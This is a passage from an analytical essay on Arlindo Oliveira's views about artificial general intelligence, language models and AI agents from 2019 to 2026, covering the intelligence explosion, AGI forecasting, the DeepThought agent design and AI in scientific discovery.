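That is slightly too strong, because engineers can add a penalty for unequal treatment to the error that training reduces, although this discourages discrimination without forbidding it. Oliveira's broader point was that researchers had to reconcile statistical systems with explicit rules, at least partly, and did not yet know how. He wanted to combine the two for control, whereas Russell's reason was knowledge. Neither the interview nor the essay presents this combination as a worked-out route to AGI.

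### Why discuss something so remote?

Oliveira calls the discussions of AGI in 2019 "purely philosophical" and not much more advanced than they were in 1950. He still thinks they are worth having, because AGI would have such large consequences for society and the economy that even a remote chance of it deserves attention. His main example is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which he says is not absurd.

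He had explained the idea more fully to the lawyers. He said humans may be somewhere in the middle of the scale of intelligence, though they like to put themselves at the top, above bacteria and cats. A more intelligent system might come from simulating human brains at high speed, or from a company such as Google turning into a kind of global intelligence with access to all the data. A machine with human flexibility that thought faster and never stopped would be the last invention people had to make, since it would make the rest. Oliveira left out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

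Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each machine can improve on the one before. Suppose the first designs a successor that is 50% more capable. If every later generation manages the same, ability grows almost 58-fold in ten generations:

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7

If the gain halves each time, to 25%, then 12.5% and so on, the total never reaches 2.4 times the starting level:

1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × … ≈ 2.38

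These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody knew in 2019 which pattern was closer to the truth. Oliveira says the process could "in principle" lead to superintelligence, which fits either pattern.

The Portuguese researchers João Vinagre and Nuno Moniz were more critical of such speculation, complaining in *Inteligência Artificial: Riscos e promessas* (2020) that public debate often started from false or improbable premises, fed by fiction, marketing and futurism. Oliveira would have to answer that the stakes justify the speculation despite the low probability, but he never says how low that probability is, so readers cannot judge how much attention the speculation deserves.

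### Refusing to give a date

Oliveira allows that AGI may never exist, and that people may know only specialised systems for decades and centuries to come. He still thinks AGI should not be ruled out, because in technology generally, what is impossible today may be possible in a decade and a reality in two.

Someone who forecasts a late date claims that AGI probably will not arrive before then, and an early arrival would count against the forecast. Oliveira's two remarks commit him only to this:

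P(no AGI within 100 years) > 0 and P(AGI within 20 years) > 0

Someone who expected AGI in fifteen years could accept both statements, and so could someone who was nearly certain that it would never come. In June 2018 he had said explicitly that he was not predicting a date. Nobody knew how to build a system with the flexibility of the brain, he said, but that was different from saying that nobody would know in 10, 20 or 30 years. The word "remote" leans slightly towards the sceptics' view, but he did not infer a date from the lack of a known method.

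He supports the refusal with the record of past predictions, some far too optimistic and others far too pessimistic. AI researchers had recently solved problems that people earlier in the century had called impossible or very distant, while problems that had seemed fairly simple more than fifty years before remained open. Martins points out that experts had thought a program that could beat the best Go players was decades away, whereas the pioneers had expected machines to understand speech and translate any language within a few years. Because the mistakes run in both directions, it is more sensible to widen the range of a forecast than to move it earlier or later.

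In the 2018 talk Oliveira had suggested that the errors do follow a pattern. Under Amara's law, people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He blamed exponential growth, which people find hard to imagine, and showed a graph of all the transistors ever made. Wherever the graph stops, nearly all the growth seems to have just happened. If the total doubles every T years, the share made in the last ten is:

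1 − 2^(−10/T)

If a quantity doubles every two years, about 97% of its final value is added in the last decade shown, whether the graph ends in 2000 or 2020. Every decade therefore looks like the turning point when the graph ends there, and the curve can't be used to predict when a particular invention will come.

He also told the lawyers about the "manure crisis" of 1898, when London had 50,000 horses and New York 100,000, and experts expected the dung to bury both cities. As he tells it, a conference on the problem ended after two of its eight planned days because nobody could find a solution. The internal combustion engine then replaced the horses. The experts had extended a trend without foreseeing this invention, and anyone who predicts when AGI will arrive also has to guess at future inventions. At the Culturgest debate in June 2019, according to Instituto Superior Técnico, he repeated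 that nobody could accurately predict the future of technology. On his blog, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, he still found the crystal ball "very cloudy" after the Paris AI summit of 2025.

The January 2019 book is harder to reconcile with this. Lusa reports that Oliveira thought it reasonable to expect, probably before the end of the century, systems whose behaviour would resemble a human's, or even be indistinguishable from it, in a wide range of circumstances. This is a forecast, though a loose one that spans about eighty years.

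The difference probably lies in what he was predicting rather than in a change of mind. INESC-ID dates the writing of the book to 2017 and 2018, so he was working on it around the time he told the lawyers that he would not predict a date. The book's forecast concerns behaviour, much as Turing's test does, while the essay's standard also includes understanding, motives and consciousness. A machine could pass for human in most situations and still not be truly intelligent by that standard. Even so, behaving like a human across a wide range of circumstances takes much of the flexibility that defines AGI, so it is hard to see how he could think such behaviour probable this century and AGI remote.

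## After ChatGPT: how Oliveira judges language models and agents, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Oliveira discusses it in the chapter he wrote with Mário Figueiredo. The book came out in 2024, but the chapter treats ChatGPT and GPT-4 as recent releases, so Oliveira and Figueiredo probably finished it in 2023. Both programs are based on large language models, deep networks that learn to predict text.

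ChatGPT impressed Oliveira and his co-author, but they called it "just one more step forward" in work that deep learning had made possible. They compared it with Turing's 1950 prediction that within about fifty years a machine with a gigabyte of memory would play a five-minute imitation game well. By 2000 machines had the memory but could not pass. ChatGPT, they wrote, was arguably not far from passing with interrogators who did not know its weaknesses. That judgement held up well. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time.

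The chapter says little about general AI. The authors wrote that nobody yet knew how to reproduce human-level intelligence, but that the efforts of millions of researchers would very likely shed light on whether machines can have it. This commits them to very little, since the answer could be no.

### Why a language model is not yet an agent

By late 2023 researchers disagreed over whether language models would develop purposes of their own if companies simply made them larger. Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023), in *DeepThought*, a position paper for a machine-learning workshop, answer that this is unlikely. Their argument starts from what a language model computes. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns the probability of each token given the ones before it:

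P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁, …, wᵢ₋c)

Here wᵢ is the next token and c is the length of the context, the text the model can take into account. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so only the context changes during a conversation. The context has a limited length and starts empty in each new conversation.

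An agent, by contrast, makes intentional choices based on an internal state that includes memory. The paper lists ten characteristics of agents and finds that language models lack five: autonomy, goal-oriented behaviour, persistence, learning and intent. They have others to a limited degree; for example, reading the input is a kind of sensing, and producing a token is a kind of action.

The argument is stronger about memory than about purpose. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, could still hold a conversation and work on a crossword. His memory of the present was short-lived, yet he plainly acted on intentions. A small, temporary state limits how long an agent can pursue a goal, but it doesn't show that there is no agent.

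Programmers can also supply the missing memory from outside the model. Oliveira and his colleagues discuss systems that turn observations into text, pass them to a language model and carry out the action it selects. Some of these language agents keep a ranked list of goals, and others store their experiences and retrieve the relevant ones. Oliveira and his colleagues accept that such systems show many signs of agency, but object that their goals come from people or from random exploration, and that the systems cannot direct their own attention or examine their own reasoning.

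### DeepThought: a design based on the brain's division of labour

The paper proposes a remedy, also called DeepThought, that borrows from three theories of the brain. According to complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus learns quickly from single events while the neocortex learns slowly and extracts general principles. In global workspace theory, many unconscious processes compete for attention, and the brain broadcasts the winning information to all of them. In Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention.

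In DeepThought, a model of the world and separate modules for language, vision and hearing do the fast, automatic processing. A supervisor module selects what deserves attention and sends it to all the others. The system stores what it has attended to, in order, so it can later describe the steps of its reasoning.

Its motivation comes from a reinforcement learning module, which receives a reward for actions that improve the world model's predictions. The paper gives no formula, but the simplest version would be:

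reward = prediction error before acting − prediction error afterwards

A robot would get a reward for pushing an unfamiliar box and discovering how heavy it is, but not for watching television static, because the static remains as unpredictable as before. Such a system would choose its own short-term goals, although its designers would still have chosen its underlying drive to learn.

DeepThought combines two of the routes to a digital mind. Its overall plan follows principles of the brain, while its modules get their abilities from data, without any need to simulate neurons. The design is still a sketch, because the paper doesn't specify how training would adjust the modules and reports no experiment. It says only that the result would have important characteristics of agency, not that it would be AGI. It also doesn't address Stuart Russell's warning, in the same 2019 booklet as Oliveira's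 essay, that a machine able to invent its own goals would be extremely dangerous.

Oliveira made a similar point about motivation in a March 2024 interview with *Mais Educativa*, a Portuguese education magazine. He said that people's use of language is closely tied to plans, goals and motivations, which the models lack completely, and that the models also have no consciousness, emotions or free will. The missing emotions, like empathy in the 2019 essay, matter less for AGI than the missing goals.

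He also said that human control over AI was total "at this moment". He found it hard to predict whether people would ever lose it, but said that if they did, legislation would deal with the problem by imposing specific rules. This is the weakest part of the interview, because it's unclear what laws could do after a loss of control. Laws bind the people and companies that build AI, so they can help prevent such a loss.

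### Agents as research partners

Oliveira's book *A Inteligência Artificial Generativa* appeared in January 2025. On his web page for the English edition, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, he leaves open whether machines will ever truly think, reason or feel, and whether they could one day have rights and responsibilities. INESC-ID's announcement of the book quotes a chatbot built on the text, so the quotations are not reliable as Oliveira's own words. At the Lisbon Book Fair that June, he discussed with Figueiredo and Luísa Coheur whether AI could develop emotions or a conscience, according to INESC-ID's *Thinking machines are a promise or a threat?* (2025).

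Oliveira (2025) is more definite about science. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a paper based on a January talk at the Lisbon Academy of Sciences, he expects AI to turn from a background tool into a collaborator. Agents would split a complex task into smaller goals, search the literature, simulate experiments and propose hypotheses, changing their approach as results came in. A language model could also look up articles or data before answering, so it would make up fewer facts and readers could check its sources.

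His most striking example is a paper written by a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. A workshop at a major AI conference accepted it after reviewers assessed it without knowing the author. Oliveira takes this to show that machines can produce new scientific results on their own. This is modest evidence for such a large claim, because Sakana submitted three papers, only one was accepted, and the workshop had invited reports of methods that failed. Oliveira also attributes the paper to a technique that evolves populations of models, but the work he cites describes a search through a branching tree of experiments. He discloses that GPT-4o, Gemini and other AI tools helped him research, summarise and draft his own paper, so its exact wording is a poor guide to his opinions.

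Oliveira's slides for a May 2025 talk in the Azores include examples of models reasoning. He introduces them with dual process theory, which divides human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. A model that writes out its intermediate steps does something resembling System 2 thinking.

In the hardest example, a ship has to move fuel along a 200-mile canal. It starts with 30,000 gallons but can carry only 10,000, burns 50 gallons a mile, and can leave fuel in tanks that stand every two miles. With more than 20,000 gallons left, the ship needs three loads and two return trips, so each two-mile stretch costs 500 gallons. With two loads the cost falls to 300, and with one it falls to 100. The model on the slides calculates:

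30,000 − (20 × 500) − (34 × 300) − (46 × 100) = 5,200 gallons

The plan is impressive but not the best solution. At mile 106 the ship has 10,100 gallons, and the model's plan then uses an extra 200 gallons to go back for the last 100. If the ship leaves those 100 behind, it arrives with 5,300. The model used the right method but didn't account for an exception to it, and the result looks convincing unless someone checks the arithmetic.

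The slides then turn to agents and show the DeepThought design again, but they define an agent less strictly than the 2023 paper did. An agent needs memory, planning and the autonomy to act in the world, and it follows the instructions and pursues the goals it receives. Such an agent could do useful research on a question a person gave it, even if it had no curiosity of its own.

### The stochastic-parrot objection

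Oliveira took up the best-known objection to language models in a column for the newspaper *Público*, "Papagaios estocásticos ou os cientistas do futuro?" ("Stochastic parrots or the scientists of the future?"). It appeared on 1 September, almost certainly in 2025, since INESC-ID had posted a notice about it by 10 September that year. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues had introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021, arguing that a language model strings together word sequences according to how often they combine in its training text, without reference to what the words mean.

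According to *AI and future knowledge*, a notice from the computer science department (DEI) at Instituto Superior Técnico, Oliveira argues that AI may surpass human scientists at creating knowledge in the near future. He cites the models' abilities in complex tasks, new techniques that keep improving them, and early signs of genuinely new discoveries. A notice from INESC-ID agrees with DEI's that he foresees close collaboration between human and digital scientists, but it presents his other views more cautiously. It refers to a future that may be "near or far" and attributes to "others" the belief that models will go beyond statistics.

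Some newness is easy for any system that samples words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 20 tokens is:

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

GPT-3's training text contained about half a trillion words, according to Oliveira's slides. Nearly every possible sequence of words is therefore missing from it, but nearly all of these are gibberish. The parrot objection is only strong as a doubt about whether a model can find the rare new sequences that are true and useful. Settling that requires checking what the models produce. Defining how they sample words isn't enough, because the probabilities might depend on a great deal of structure that the network has learned about the world.

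Oliveira seems to have another reply. An INESC-ID notice about his appearance on the podcast *Despolariza*, probably from 2026, opens with "The human brain is also a statistical machine." If that is right, being statistical cannot by itself prevent a system from creating knowledge, since people create it. But the comparison does not show that a language model uses statistics as effectively as a brain does. A brain also constantly receives evidence from its own actions, and Oliveira's next argument is about this difference.

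### Three kinds of learning, and what agents would add

Oliveira made that argument in an article for *O Jornal Económico*, published by 8 November 2025, when DEI had a summary online. DEI's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of (truly) new knowledge* reports that he traces three achievements of recent decades to three kinds of learning.

- **Supervised learning** made facial recognition possible. The program learns from photographs that people have labelled with names.
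- **Reinforcement learning** produced programs that play games by themselves, such as AlphaGo.
- **Self-supervised learning** led to fluent text generation. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the answers. The program hides the next word, predicts it and then compares the prediction with the word that actually follows.

For text, the usual measure of error is:

error = −log₂ P(actual next word)

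Suppose the text reads "The capital of Portugal is Lisbon". If the model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 1/4, the error is 2, and if training raises the probability to 1/2, the error falls to 1. To reduce its error over billions of sentences, a model has to pick up grammar and many facts.

DEI reports that, despite this progress, the systems remain limited by the knowledge they were trained on. That worry is reasonable for programs that learn from labels or texts, which people supplied, but not for all reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely by playing against itself. Oliveira and Figueiredo wrote in their chapter that such programs found, within days, strategies that people had not discovered in millennia.

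Oliveira expects groundbreaking discoveries from agents that interact with their surroundings and keep learning. An agent in a chemistry laboratory could propose a compound, have a robot make it, measure its properties and use the result to choose the next one. The measurements would give the agent information that no training text contained, so it could learn something nobody knew.

The difficulty is the time it takes to gain experience. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. A laboratory that ran 100 experiments a day would take about 134 years to run as many. Agents in the physical world therefore have to learn far more from each attempt. The delay matters much less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many results quickly.

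### Opinions without dates in 2026

An essay for Elon University gives the clearest sign of what Oliveira thought at the start of 2026. In *Will AI systems mostly amplify or erode human capacities*, Oliveira (2026) expects AI systems to keep becoming more powerful and widespread. He opposes slowing innovation and asks schools to teach people to think. He says no automated system can easily replace skills such as critical reasoning, abstraction and the ability to question premises. This is in tension with the claim that AI may soon surpass scientists, who need all of these skills. He names no route to AGI in the essay and gives no date.

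In September he spoke to Portugal's public broadcaster about the risks. RTP's *Investigador português admite riscos conceptuais da IA e apela à regulamentação* (2026) quotes him describing a "vast spectrum of opinions", from the most conservative to the belief that the dangers have a reasonable probability of becoming real. He accepts that there is no "zero risk" but doesn't otherwise say where he stands in that range.

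### Two statements from 2019, tested against later results

In a 2019 essay, Oliveira described the AI systems of the time as "idiots savants", each able to do one thing. That description was already becoming outdated. In February 2019 OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task, though it did most of them badly. By May 2025 Oliveira's own slides listed the American bar exam, the US medical licensing exam and a sommelier exam among the exams GPT-4 had passed. Passing an exam is easier than practising law or medicine, but a program that can attempt all three exams can do more than one thing.

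AGI requires both breadth and competence, and a system can have breadth without competence. The exam results show that the term "idiots savants" no longer fits every AI system, but they do not show that GPT-4 could match a person across tasks.

He also said that, for the moment, it was unthinkable that a machine could discover relativity. AI systems have since made more limited discoveries, including the new antibiotics and previously unknown antimalarial compounds cited in Oliveira's 2025 paper on science. These discoveries count against the idea that a machine can only repeat what people already know. But in such searches, researchers decide in advance which properties a molecule should have, and laboratory tests can show whether a candidate works.

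Relativity did not begin with a target of that kind. In 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had already published the equation that relates time for a moving observer, t′, to time for one at rest, t:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the observer's speed, x is the position of the event and c is the speed of light. Lorentz regarded t′ as a mathematical aid. In 1905 Einstein took it as the time a moving clock really shows, and gave up the assumption that all observers agree on which events happen at the same moment. Nobody had set this as a problem with an answer to check, and he had to recognise which familiar idea was wrong.

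The drug searches make it harder to call such a discovery by a machine unthinkable, but they don't show that a machine could make one. A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts written before 1905 and see whether it made Einstein's discovery, but there may be too little text to train a strong model.
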